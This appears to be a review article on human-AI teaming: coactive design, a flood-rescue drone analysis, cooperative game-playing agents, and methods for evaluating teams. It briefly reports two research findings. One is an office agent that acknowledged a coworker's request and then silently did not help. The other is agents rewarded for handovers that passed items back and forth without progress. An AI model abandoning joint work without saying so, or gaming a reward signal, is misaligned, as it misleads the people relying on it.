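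They doubted that any machine then existing or expected soon could enter fully into a compact. At best, they thought, a machine might one day be a team member the way a young child or a novice can be, taking language literally and missing much of the nuance. The part about language is now out of date, because language models can handle casual instructions and discuss a change of goal.

Commitment has proved harder to design. The office agent that Qadri and colleagues studied reacted to a coworker's request for help and then didn't help, so the rest of the team stayed silent. Klein and colleagues had described this kind of breakdown, in which a party abandons the joint work without signalling that it has done so.

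### Teammate or tool?

In *Can robots be teammates?* (2007), Victoria Groom and Clifford Nass questioned the aim of making robots teammates. They compared robots with the requirements for successful team members identified in research on human teams. They argued that robots lack humanlike mental models and a sense of self, so people may find them untrustworthy and reject them. They suggested that designers define other structures for groups of people and robots.

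Shneiderman objects to the teammate metaphor because of the designs it leads to, so his objection would hold even if people welcomed the robots. According to Tong, he prefers to speak of "tool-like appliances" and remotely operated devices, because these terms steer designers towards predictable results and clear responsibility.

A US National Academies committee answered both kinds of doubt in *Human-AI Teaming* (2022). It defined a team as an interdependent group whose members have their own roles and work towards a goal. People and animals make good teams by this definition, so a teammate need not be human or anyone's equal. Control is a separate matter, because a team can give one member the final say. Like Shneiderman, the committee considers humanlike features in an AI system misleading.

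This reply shows that engineers can use the word "teammate" without implying that a machine is a person. Finding out how users will understand the word would take experiments.

Nass had run an experiment himself, with B. J. Fogg and Youngme Moon, reported in *Can computers be teammates?* (1996). They had 56 people work with a computer, told some that they and the computer depended on each other, and gave some a shared team identity with it. The shared identity made no difference. People who believed they depended on the computer felt they were on a team with it, thought its information was better, and conformed to it more.

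James Walliser and colleagues (2019) tested the "teammate" label more directly in *Team Structure and Team Building Improve Human–Machine Teaming With Autonomous Agents*. When participants treated their partner as a teammate rather than a tool, their attitudes and teamwork improved, but their performance did not. In a second experiment, having participants set goals and clarify roles with their partner before starting improved everything the researchers measured, including performance.

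These were laboratory experiments with much simpler machines than today's, but they suggest that calling a machine a teammate mostly produces goodwill. That goodwill is risky because people who conform more readily to a machine are probably more prone to automation bias, which partly supports Shneiderman.

The two camps agree more on design than on vocabulary. A good power tool needs the same two characteristics that Christoffersen and Woods (2002), in *How to make automated systems team players*, said designers must build in from the beginning. Users must be able to see what the machine is doing and will do next, and to redirect it easily.

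Tool and teammate designs differ in whether the machine should also monitor and influence the person. A drone built as a tool would wait for orders. A drone built as a teammate might notice that the operator had stopped responding and offer to take over the mapping. Such an offer is useful if the operator is likely to miss something and the drone can reliably tell. If the drone can't tell, its offers would only interrupt. *No AI Is an Island* (Johnson and Vera, 2019) argues that systems need more collaborative skills as they become more intelligent, though many people would expect the opposite.

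### Coactive design

The best-developed method for building such skills comes from the group that ran the block-carrying experiment with a silent agent. *Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2010) objected that engineers concentrated on making a machine able to do a job alone, or on how much freedom to allow it, and only then considered what it and its human partner would need from each other. But working with a partner changes how the work is done, as a musician plays the same piece differently in a duet than in a solo.

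Help therefore works only if one partner can give it and the other can use it. If a person can advise a robot on its route, the navigation software must be able to use the advice. A robot that plans its whole route in one step and then drives it cannot act on a warning about a flooded underpass. Engineers who add teamwork at the end may therefore have to rewrite parts they thought they had finished.

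Johnson et al., in a 2014 paper also called *Coactive Design*, reduced the requirements to three, each of which runs in both directions:

- **Observability.** Each party can see what it needs to know about the other's status and knowledge, and can interpret it.
- **Predictability.** Each party can rely on the other's next actions when planning its own.
- **Directability.** Each party can influence the other, through an order, a suggestion or a warning.

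Designers should aim for enough of each, because too much information can be as harmful as too little. What counts as enough depends on how the parties rely on each other. Sometimes one party can't do the job alone. A blind person, for example, needs a guide dog's sight, and therefore also needs a way to tell the dog where to go. In other cases the help is optional, as when a colleague mentions that it has started to rain. Johnson et al. suggest that great teams often differ from good ones in how they handle optional help. The software pilot in the drone-crew experiments was weak at this because it seldom offered information before a crewmate asked.

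### An interdependence analysis for flood rescue

Johnson et al. break the work into subtasks and rate each party on every subtask to find where the parties could help each other. The ratings use four colours, whose meanings depend on whether the party is doing the subtask or helping with it.

| Colour | Party doing the subtask | Party helping |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Can do it | Could make it more efficient |
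| Yellow | Can do it, but not always reliably | Could make it more reliable |
| Orange | Can do part of it | The subtask needs this help |
| Red | Can't do it | Can't help |

Here is a small analysis for the flood-rescue drone. Each pair of colours gives the party doing the subtask first and the helper second.

| Subtask | Drone does it, operator helps | Operator does it, drone helps | Design requirement |
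|---|---|---|---|
| Hold steady in gusts | Green, red | Red, red | The drone must do this reliably by itself |
| Choose the next search area | Yellow, yellow | Yellow, yellow | The drone announces the area and its reason before leaving, and accepts a correction |
| Judge a faint heat signal | Yellow, yellow | Orange, orange | The drone asks before moving on, shows the image and acts on the answer |
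| Map the passable streets | Green, green | Orange, orange | Both can see which streets are finished, so either can continue |
| Decide whom the boats fetch first | Yellow, yellow | Green, green | The drone shows travel times and warns of blocked routes; only the operator's choice goes to the boats |

The heat signal shows how colours lead to requirements. The drone sometimes mistakes a warm chimney for a person. The operator could correct it but isn't there to see the roof, so they need the image (observability). They also need to know that the drone will ask before it flies on, or they would have to watch every roof (predictability). Their answer has to change what the drone does (directability).

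The designer must also decide what the machine does if nobody answers. A robot that Terrence Fong built for his 2001 thesis sent its operator a picture of an obstacle with a yes-or-no question about whether it could drive through. If no answer came in time, the robot decided for itself. A safer default for the rescue drone would be to mark the roof and come back.

In the first row, the radio delay leaves the operator unable to correct for gusts, so no interface will help and the engineers should put their effort into the flight software. In the last row, the drone could rank survivors by travel time, but a fire service will probably want a person to make that choice. The colours rate only what each party is able to do, so designers have to add limits on authority themselves.

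Johnson et al. used the method in 2013 in a contest run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. Teams remotely operated a simulated humanoid robot that had to walk over rough ground, drive a vehicle and connect a hose, with a network delay of at least half a second. DARPA limited bandwidth to encourage autonomous solutions. Their team accepted this penalty and designed for an operator and a robot working together. It came first of 26 teams with 52 points, ahead of the runners-up with 39.

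Their analysis showed that the operator could recognise the hose easily, so they had the operator drag a virtual hose onto the robot's view of the scene instead of writing recognition software. The operator also positioned the robot's hands with a virtual arm, which turned red when the real arm couldn't reach. The virtual arm accounted for 99% of arm commands in the hose task, so an engineer who looked only at the usage figures might have removed the older method of controlling single joints. The team kept it, and without it they would have failed three of the five hose runs.

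The win is encouraging but weak evidence for the method, since the winners were its own inventors. No equally skilled team entered with the same robot and a different method, so we can't tell how much of the win came from the analysis and how much from good programming.

### From interviews to requirements

Coactive design works best when the designers already understand the job. McDermott, Dominguez and colleagues (2018) wrote the *Human-Machine Teaming Systems Engineering Guide* for developers who have to learn the job from others. They worked at MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, and at the Air Force's research laboratory. They observed that plenty of advice on teaming had been published, but developers rarely used it to design operational systems.

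They sorted that advice into ten themes. Observability, predictability and directability are three of them. Others include directing attention, common ground and calibrated trust, which means that people know when to rely on the machine and when to check it. Engineers then adapt the general advice in three steps:

1. They interview people who do the job, at least three to five for each role, for about 90 minutes each.
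2. They mark each useful statement in the notes with the themes it concerns.
3. They turn the statements into requirements that developers can test.

One Army planner wanted to be able to override route-analysis software because a dry creek bed may be impassable after three days of rain. This is an example of directability, which requires that an operator can redirect the machine's tasks. For an automated telescope, that general rule became two specific ones. The operator must be able to change the scan pattern and to step in if the telescope starts to close its dome.

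Each requirement is easy to test on its own, but a telescope could meet all of them and still distract its operator, because no single requirement covers how they work together. McDermott and colleagues warn that some of the general requirements may contradict each other, because no one system needs them all.

The guide also provides an interview for judging existing systems and applies it to a prototype for controlling several uncrewed vehicles. A progress bar showed users what the software was working on, but the software sometimes started a manoeuvre on its own, and users then had to investigate why. The guide classes this as a lack of observability. Vehicles with a failed sensor also carried on until the operator noticed, which the guide classes as a lack of adaptability, another of its themes. It suggests that software could step in when a sensor fails and notify the operator.

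### Patterns and playbooks

Designers can also reuse arrangements that have worked elsewhere. In 2019 Jurriaan van Diggelen and Matthew Johnson proposed team design patterns, simple diagrams of who does which work and who supports whom. In a pattern for the flood-rescue drone, the drone might search while the operator directs the boats. When the drone finds an unclear signal, both examine the image, then return to their own jobs. A designer could try the same pattern for a radiologist and scan-reading software.

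The prototype that MITRE examined used a related idea called a playbook. The operator calls a play, which is a template for reaching a particular goal, and the machine fills in the details. The operator can restrict the play further, for example by ordering a sweep of the harbour from the east side only. According to the National Academies, plays reduce operators' workload even in conditions their designers didn't plan for. They also give the operator and the machine a shared vocabulary and a standard for judging the result. The committee warns that an operator who hands over work in larger pieces may know less about what is happening and be slower to notice when something needs correcting.

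Patterns do not specify who decides when to change from one to another. A 2021 review by Gloria Calhoun, which the National Academies cite, found that performance is generally better and workload lower when the person decides than when the machine does, though the research base is small. People can also prepare for a change they have chosen. However, the machine may need to prompt an overloaded operator.

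### Partners that learn to cooperate

In all of these methods, engineers write down how the machine should cooperate. A machine can instead learn to cooperate by playing a cooperative game many thousands of times. People are too slow and expensive for that much practice, so researchers at first trained agents with copies of themselves, a method called self-play.

Hengyuan Hu and colleagues (2020) explained the trouble with self-play using a game with ten levers, in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*. Two players who can't talk each pull one lever and score only if they choose the same one. Nine levers pay 1 point, and the tenth pays 0.9. An agent and its copy will learn to pull one of the nine, say the fourth, and score 1 every time. If that agent meets one from a separate training run, which may have settled on any of the nine, its average score is

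$$\frac{1}{9} \times 1 \approx 0.11$$

Two strangers who both pulled the one lever that differs from the rest would score 0.9. Self-play never leads to that choice, because each agent trains with a copy that shares all its arbitrary habits, so those habits never lower its score during training.

Micah Carroll and colleagues (2019) found the same problem in a game based on *Overcooked*, in which two cooks make and deliver soup in a cramped kitchen. Agents trained through self-play did very well with copies of themselves but much worse with a program that imitated human players. Agents trained with an imitation of human play did better, and the pattern was similar but weaker with real people. The gain seemed to come from agents adapting to how the person played.

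In the card game Hanabi, players see everyone's cards except their own and can give each other only a limited number of hints, so they depend heavily on shared conventions. Hu and colleagues built an agent that avoided arbitrary conventions, and Ho Chit Siu and colleagues (2021) had people play with it and with a simpler agent that followed fixed rules. The scores did not differ significantly, but people clearly preferred the rule-based partner and trusted it more. This fits Klein and colleagues' earlier claim that people readily hand work to simple, transparent mechanisms and hesitate over complex ones.

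Researchers have since trained agents with large, varied groups of simulated partners, in the hope that a new person will resemble one of them. Covering every possibility becomes harder when a second person joins, because the machine must also fit in with how the two people work together. Sheng and Paleja (2026), in *Beyond Partner Diversity*, tackled this in three stages:

1. They trained a pool of simulated teams, rewarding agents for actions that made a useful follow-up by a teammate more likely, and for playing differently from the other teams.
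2. They trained a program to recognise which of these teams the current play most resembles.
3. They trained the final agent with a bonus for moving the play towards that of better teams.

The bonus depends on an estimate of how good the current play is:

$$Q = \sum_m p_m S_m$$

Here p_m is how strongly the play resembles team m, and S_m is that team's quality on a scale from 0 to 1. If the play looks 70% like a team rated 0.4 and 30% like one rated 0.9, Q is 0.55. If the play resembles both teams equally a few moves later, Q rises to 0.65 and the agent earns a bonus proportional to the 0.10 increase.

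Sheng and Paleja tested the agent in *Overcooked* with 30 people, ten playing alone with a machine and 20 playing in pairs with one. They compared it with the two strongest earlier methods in three kitchens. With one person, the agent scored significantly higher than both methods in a kitchen that works like an assembly line (251 points against 217 and 174). With two people, it scored significantly higher than both in a kitchen where the players can't finish a soup without each other (479 against 435 and 423). With either team size, it did not significantly outscore both methods in the other kitchens.

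This is progress on larger teams, but under narrow conditions. The players could not talk, and the game waited until everyone had moved, so nobody was under time pressure. People still trusted the machine less than they trusted their human teammate.

One failed attempt may be more useful to designers than the scores. Handovers are a sign of teamwork, but when the researchers rewarded agents directly for them, the agents sometimes passed items back and forth without getting any closer to making a soup.

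### What designers control

Designers' tools are still incomplete. The National Academies found a shortage of methods for analysing in detail how people and machines interact, though they considered Johnson's work promising. They asked for research on several other needs:

- how a person who has been attending to something else can quickly regain situation awareness
- when a task should change hands, and who should start the change
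- how one person can manage several AI systems with different levels of automation
- how teams can work when they last for weeks, are spread over many places and change members

The committee was also unsure whether methods that improve human teams work for teams with AI in them. For example, it doubted that ordinary language was the best medium for teamwork, because it is ambiguous, and pointed out that pilots and soldiers use short codes. AI systems have since become far better at understanding language, but an order such as "search the school" is still ambiguous.

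Armed forces are keen to have such teams. *Mastering Human-Machine Warfighting Teams* (Ryseff, 2024) quotes the US Air Force's chief of staff as saying that the military that masters teaming will have "a critical advantage". RAND's *One Team, One Fight* (2025) examines the difficulties the US Army might meet when it pairs soldiers with AI for particular combat tasks. One is that close units take time to build. In the best small units, soldiers recognise each other in the dark by silhouette and gait, and the best staffs gradually absorb their commander's style. RAND also expects lessons from civilian work to need substantial adaptation.

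Designers control what the machine shows, when it asks for input, which orders it accepts, what it does when nobody answers and which limits it can't cross. They can also plan the training. But trust, shared habits and a sense of what a partner will do next have to develop through use, and they may develop badly. The National Academies reports that in the drone-crew experiments, the human members gradually adopted the software pilot's way of working and coordination broke down across the whole crew, which nobody had designed. Its committee thinks a machine could spread good habits in the same way, and reports that coaching in coordination improved teamwork in practice resuscitations.

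Designers can at least create conditions for good habits to form. In Walliser's second experiment, a session for setting goals and roles before the work was enough to raise performance, and a fire service could hold one before each flood season. Software updates are a bigger threat, because one update can change when the drone asks for help and make its operators' expectations wrong. The service would benefit from treating such an update like the arrival of a new crew member and having operators practise with the drone before relying on it again.

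## Can a teaming relationship be evaluated reliably?

To find out whether such practice has worked, the fire service needs to test the operator and the drone together. The test has to be reliable, meaning that it gives much the same result when repeated, whoever runs it, if nothing important has changed. It also has to be valid, meaning that it measures teaming rather than something related, such as how well the drone flies or how much the crew likes it. A test can be reliable without being valid, just as bathroom scales can consistently read two kilograms too high.

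Reliability is harder to check than it looks, because people often agree by chance. Suppose two observers watch the same 100 handovers between operators and drones, and each rates 90 of them as good. Even if they rated at random, they would agree on about 82, since 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, allows for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

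Here p_o is the observers' rate of agreement and p_e is the rate expected by chance. If the observers agree on 86 handovers, kappa is about 0.22, on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Their 86% agreement is therefore weak evidence that they mean the same thing by a good handover.

### What researchers measure

Most researchers start with how well the task went. Kargarnovin, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *From testbeds to high-stakes work*, reviewed 104 studies of human-AI teaming and found that performance was the most common subject, followed by trust. Each of the usual measures can mislead:

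| Measure | Usual method | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Task results | Scores, times and errors | One strong member can make up for poor teamwork |
| Coordination | Counts of messages or handovers | More activity may mean more confusion |
| Trust | A questionnaire after the session | People can trust a machine that doesn't deserve it |
| Workload | The person's own rating | A low rating may mean that the person has stopped checking |
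| Situation awareness | Questions during a pause in the simulation | People who expect questions may watch more closely than usual |

The drone-crew experiments show why task results are a weak measure of teaming. Crews with a software pilot matched novice crews on the overall score but volunteered less information. Lyons and colleagues consider this difference critical because effective crews volunteer more information than they request, a sign that members anticipate each other's needs. *Conversation dynamics in a multiplayer video game with knowledge asymmetry* reports that crews with a software pilot also communicated more rigidly and did worse at overcoming unexpected obstacles. A test with only routine targets would not have revealed their difficulty with obstacles.

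Counting coordination directly doesn't solve the problem. Kotalwar and colleagues, who studied simulated data-analysis teams, measured how evenly members shared the initiative:

$$H = \frac{-\sum_u p_u \log p_u}{\log n}$$

Here p_u is the share of the initiative that member u took, and n is the number of members. H is 1 if everyone took an equal share and 0 if one member took all of it. A pair that split the initiative 90 to 10 would score 0.47.

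When an AI agent worked with a simulated researcher, giving the pair a shared record of who knew what raised H from 0.37 to 0.69 and messages from 3.5 to 9.5 a session. The average task score fell from 0.68 to 0.64, a drop too small to mean much. The pair looked far more like a team, but their work did not improve.

Trust poses a different problem because the word has several meanings. *Same Team Label, Different Evidence* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes trust in the AI, trust between human teammates, trust in the mixed team and trust in the organisation that uses the system. For example, a crew might trust its drone but distrust the department that bought it.

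A person who accepts every suggestion from a machine also accepts the wrong ones, so high trust is not the aim. Someone who rejects most of the bad suggestions and a few of the good ones may report less trust but make better decisions. Counting correct acceptances and rejections is therefore more useful than asking people how much they trust the machine, although it requires a task with known answers.

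Questionnaires remain the only practical way to learn what people felt, and researchers have checked some of them poorly. *Improving the State of the Art for Training Human-AI Teams* (2025) lists several that predicted good results in groups but had never been compared with a similar measure. For one questionnaire on team cohesion, the developers had checked validity but not reliability. Another suits only teams working in the same place, so it cannot be used for an operator and a distant drone.

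Newer questionnaires are designed for work with machines. In *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork*, Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues (2026) developed two, one on how cooperative a partner seems and one on whether people perceive a team, and tested them in several settings, including the card game Hanabi and work with a language model. These scales may measure perceptions well, but perceptions don't always match results. In the earlier Hanabi experiment, people preferred the rule-based partner but did not score significantly better with it.

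Workload ratings have a similar limit. In the block-carrying experiment, as the agent's autonomy rose, students found it easier to manage but harder to follow. Questions about situation awareness would have detected the second effect. But they usually test only what the person knows, and a team also needs the machine to have a correct picture of the person.

### Do studies of teaming study teams?

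Even a perfect measure is of little use for evaluating teaming if the people and machines in the experiment are not a team. *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (Hughes and Habli, 2026) examined 252 papers on human-AI teaming and set aside 111 of them because they used the term only for the performance of a system that included people and AI, without describing the arrangement further.

They then took 54 experiments from 53 papers and sorted them by how the members depended on each other, whether they could do each other's jobs, who led and how they communicated. Five kinds of team had at least three experiments each:

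| Kind of team | Members | How they work | Experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI assistant | One person, one AI | The AI advises, then the person decides | 18 |
| Ad hoc dependency | Three or more | Different jobs, shared leadership | 11 |
| Ad hoc forced dependency | One person, one AI | Back and forth, because neither can finish alone; one leads | 6 |
| Paired equanimity | One person, one AI | Same job, shared leadership | 4 |
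| Group equanimity | Three or more | Same job, shared leadership | 3 |

In 34% of the experiments, the AI was an assistant. In one, it suggested what a picture showed, such as a church or a breed of dog, and the person gave the final answer. Under the four tests for a team, this counts as collaboration rather than teaming, so the experiment's results are weak evidence about a drone that proposes swapping tasks.

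Hughes and Habli calculate that a strict definition would exclude 25 of the 54 experiments. It would drop the assistants, and also the two "equanimity" kinds, because strict definitions require people and AI to have unique abilities. The second exclusion is doubtful because members who can do each other's jobs are the ones who can swap tasks during the work, so those seven experiments are among the better candidates for teaming. In the other 35 experiments in the table, members could not exchange jobs.

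The sorting also has a reliability problem because one author did it alone. Shi and colleagues had several people read papers, and their results suggest that a second reader might often have disagreed. One pair of readers agreed on the basic human arrangement in 9 of 16 papers, and another pair in 7 of 15, before a lead reviewer settled the differences.

Shi and colleagues read 86 papers in full. Of these, 74 had looked like core evidence from their titles and abstracts, meaning that they directly reported on an identifiable arrangement of people and AI. After the full reading, 36 of the 74 no longer qualified. Some only helped to explain a mechanism, some were background theory, and eight did not make clear who had worked with whom.

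The vocabulary was not a reliable guide to what the papers studied either. Terms such as "teamwork" or "collaboration" described the results in 14 of the 27 papers about one person and one AI, and in 20 of the 23 about several people working together. One paper studied endoscopists who reviewed videos of lesions with AI support, and another studied four-person intensive-care teams with an AI agent. Only the second can show how clinicians coordinate, but a reviewer who searched for team vocabulary might well combine the two.

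One person and one machine can still be a team, so papers that study such pairs are not always wrong to use the word. The objection is that evidence about a pair doesn't carry over to a group. In a group, it matters who sees the machine's output. If a warning reaches only the navigator, the navigator has to pass it on before it can help the pilot. Only 20 of the 86 papers specified who could see the output. Shi and colleagues chose the papers to cover varied arrangements, so these counts show what can go wrong but not how common it is across the field.

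Two language models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, also did the sorting task, using only titles, abstracts and similar details. Across four runs, they agreed unanimously on whether 53 of the papers were core evidence, but 17 of those answers (32%) contradicted the full-text reading, so their sorting was fairly reliable but not valid.

A more direct test of teaming would plant events that a team handles differently from a person with a tool. For the flood-rescue drone, each of the four features of a team suggests one:

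| Feature | Planted event | What a team would do |
|---|---|---|
| Shared goal | News arrives that everyone has left the district | The drone proposes searching elsewhere |
| Mutual dependence | A faint heat signal appears that the software can't classify | The drone asks, and the answer changes what it does |
| Initiative | Water closes a street on the boats' route | The drone warns the operator unprompted |
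| Tasks change hands | The operator has to deal with an injured colleague | The drone takes over the mapping, then hands it back with a list of unfinished streets |

Observers can score each event as it happens, and a second observer can check the scores. The events have to vary between sessions, or crews will learn the test instead of how to work as a team.

### Testbeds

Planting such events requires a testbed, a simulated task in which researchers study people and machines together. Michigan Engineering's *A common language to describe and assess human-agent teams* (2025) describes a review of 103 testbeds from 235 studies. Of these, 58 paired one person with one agent, and 8 had several of each. Only two let either the person or the machine lead, and the way teams worked stayed fixed over time. A testbed with fixed roles cannot show how well people and machines hand tasks to each other.

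According to Verhagen and colleagues, researchers have used most of these testbeds only once or twice, which makes results hard to compare. Three groups studied how people's trust in a machine develops or recovers, one in a simulated warehouse, one in a first-person shooter and one in a search-and-rescue game on a flat grid. If their results differ, the cause may be the machine's behaviour or the game.

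New testbeds keep appearing for understandable reasons. *A Human Multi-Agent Teaming Testbed, Escape Room Simulation* describes one whose developers wanted to adjust the agents' autonomy and how much people could see of them. They built their own because they found few existing simulations that met their needs and were openly available.

Many of the tasks are games. Hughes and Habli found that 17 papers used commercial games and that winning was the team's goal in 20. Games are cheap and harmless, and they produce a score immediately. But their rules give the team a shared goal, which removes some of the difficulty of teamwork. In a real flood, the operator may want to search one more street when the drone has to save its battery. The stakes also differ, since trusting a bad suggestion loses points in a game but could lead to deaths in a flood.

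Short experiments don't show how a team develops. In *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) found that studies often look at isolated phases of a team's life. Kargarnovin and colleagues therefore want longer studies in real workplaces. Early results may be a poor guide to how people later work with a machine, since Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, cite research in which trust in AI teammates tended to fall over time because people had overestimated them at first.

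In some experiments, a hidden person plays the machine, a method called "Wizard of Oz" that lets researchers test an interface before anyone has built the software. However, a person understands hints and notices a colleague's hesitation, so the simulated machine may be a better teammate than any real one, and it won't make a real machine's mistakes. Hughes and Habli excluded four of the 57 experimental papers they found because the experiments involved no AI.

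### How many teams a test needs

Teams differ a great deal, and this variation can hide a real improvement. Suppose researchers want to know whether a new interface raises a team's score by 3 points, when scores vary between teams with a standard deviation of 10. They compare two groups, or arms, one with each interface. The number of teams each arm needs is

$$n = \frac{2\,(z_{\alpha/2} + z_{\beta})^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2} = \frac{2 \times (1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times 10^2}{3^2} \approx 175$$

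Here σ is the standard deviation and δ is the gain the researchers want to detect. The value 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, the chance of reporting a difference when there is none. The value 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, the chance of detecting a real gain. They need 350 teams in total. Having three people per team instead of one triples recruitment but doesn't reduce the number of teams needed, because teammates influence each other and produce one team score.

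Few experiments come close to that size. *Using fNIRS to Identify Transparency- and Reliability-Sensitive Markers of Trust*, a brain-imaging study, had 38 students in 19 teams. The main drone-crew comparison had ten crews of each kind. An experiment with ten teams in each arm, and the same variation as in the example, has a good chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 12 or 13 points.

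Smaller studies also exaggerate the effects they detect. If the true gain is 3 points, an experiment with ten teams in each arm will find a significant difference only about one time in ten. The difference must reach nearly 9 points to be significant, so any significant gain will be at least about three times the true one. Two careful laboratories can therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same interface, and a larger study may later seem to fail to reproduce an effect that is real but small.

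Researchers need far fewer teams if each one tries both interfaces. If teams' scores on the two interfaces have a correlation of 0.5, about 88 teams are enough instead of 350. Teams get better with practice, so half of them should start with each interface. This design doesn't work for comparing two kinds of training, because teams can't unlearn the first before starting the second.

### When the model changes

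An experiment with 350 teams takes more than four months at four sessions a day, and the supplier may replace the model before the last session.

An update can invalidate a team's test result because the test measured a particular machine together with people who had got used to it. If the new version is 3 points more accurate on its own, the gain is as large as the effect the researchers were looking for. If the update also changes when the machine prompts operators for help, their expectations will be wrong, and the team could perform worse even though the machine improved. When the supplier hosts the model, users may not notice the change.

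When a model is updated, an earlier result still holds for the old version, but how far it applies to the new one depends on what was studied. The finding that reviewers miss rare errors concerns human attention, so it should hold after most updates. A finding that people work better with one model than with another becomes outdated much sooner. Kotalwar and colleagues used one model, DeepSeek V3.2, for every participant in their simulation, so differences between models could not affect their comparison of team structures. It remains unclear whether the results would be the same with another model.

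### Three tiers of evaluation

Testing every version on hundreds of people is not practical, so Kulveit and colleagues propose three tiers:

| Tier | What researchers test | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The machine alone | Fast, cheap screening of basic ability |
| 2 | The machine with a simulated person | Comparing designs |
| 3 | The machine with real people | Systems close to release, or a baseline for a new field |

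The proposal sensibly reserves the expensive tests for where they matter most, but its first tier could reject a good partner. Kulveit and colleagues themselves cite a 2021 paper showing that the most accurate AI can be a worse teammate because people struggle to predict it. Tier 1 should therefore set only a minimum standard, and designers should let several models advance.

They also sketch a first real test, in which software developers would fix genuine faults in open-source programs under four conditions: developers alone, AI alone, and the two together, either in real time or taking turns. The AI-alone condition, which most experiments with generative AI lack, makes it possible to calculate complementarity. Researchers would record how many faults were fixed in each condition, how long that took, and how often developers were right to accept or overrule the AI. The developers would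 also work unaided before and after, to show whether their skills had changed.

If developers varied as much as the teams in the earlier example, and the study had to detect a gain of 3 points, the three conditions with people in them would need 525 developers. This design would be a good test of whether the AI is useful, but a weaker test of teaming, which also depends on whether the agent asked at the right moment or recovered from a misunderstanding. Kulveit and colleagues include both in their list of measures, but concede that the established methods need surveys or trained observers and don't scale. Before software can score teamwork from activity logs, researchers have to show that the signals in the logs measure what they are assumed to measure.

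### Simulated partners

Simulated people make the second tier easy to run. Kotalwar and colleagues ran 1,482 sessions, covering 38 tasks and 13 arrangements of team members and rules, with three runs of each combination. They could change one rule and hold everything else fixed, which is impossible with real teams.

Kotalwar and colleagues warn that the language models they use to simulate colleagues may vary less than real people in strategy and in how readily they speak up. Kulveit and colleagues add that such simulations probably underrepresent fatigue, emotion and cognitive bias. These omissions matter most for safety, because a simulated operator who never gets bored will keep checking the drone's suggestions all night, which would make human oversight look better than it is. When both partners run on the same model, they may also understand vague messages from each other that a real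 person would not.

Both papers conclude that simulations should help prepare tests with people, not replace them. Researchers can check how far to trust a simulation by testing, say, six designs with both simulated partners and real people. If the two methods rank the designs in the same order, the simulation is useful for choosing between similar designs later. The check has to include the failures that matter, such as a machine confidently giving bad advice, and researchers need to repeat it when the model behind the simulated people changes.

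### Checklists and shared testbeds

The easiest remedy is better reporting. Hughes and Habli offer twelve questions for authors, including how many people and AI systems took part, who led, and whether members could do each other's jobs. Shi and colleagues ask about authority, expertise, how long the relationship lasted, who saw the AI's output and what was at stake. They point out that saying who saw the output takes only a clause.

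Neither list includes the model version, which readers need in order to judge whether a result still applies. Checklists also can't repair a weak experiment, but they help readers see when a study tested an assistant, so that they can leave its results out of an average about teams.

Shared testbeds would make results easier to compare. Verhagen and colleagues want modular testbeds that let researchers change the task, the team or the machine. They describe a simulated warehouse where the robot can be 100% or 70% reliable and can respond to a mistake with an apology, a denial, a promise or an explanation, or not respond at all. *Vertical Farm* (Li, Hammad and colleagues, 2025) presents a cooperative farming simulator meant to support many kinds of study and become a standard benchmark.

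A new common testbed helps only if other laboratories adopt it, and so far most have preferred their own. If everyone used the farming simulator, researchers would agree with each other more often, but any way it differs from real work would affect all their results. Two or three shared testbeds with very different tasks would be safer, because a finding that held in all of them would be less likely to depend on a quirk of one game.

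### Monitoring after deployment

Some questions can be answered only in real use. Chan and colleagues, writing about AI in research rather than teaming, suggest that companies track how staff divide their time, look back at how well human review worked, and record incidents. A fire service could similarly log every handover and every suggestion the operator overruled, then check after each flood which of those decisions turned out to be right.

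Such logs record tired crews working with real stakes and the current version of the software. However, they lack a comparison group, so a good season may be due to mild weather. They show that an operator accepted a suggestion but not whether the operator thought about it, and crews may not report mistakes that could get them fired.

Serious failures are too rare to measure quickly. If a service completes 100 missions without one, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, by a rule of thumb that divides 3 by the number of missions. At 20 missions a year, reaching 100 takes five years, and the supplier will probably have updated the drone many times by then. The service would learn more from near misses, such as a handover after which the operator and the drone each left the same street for the other to cover. Near misses should happen often enough to compare the months before and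 after an update.
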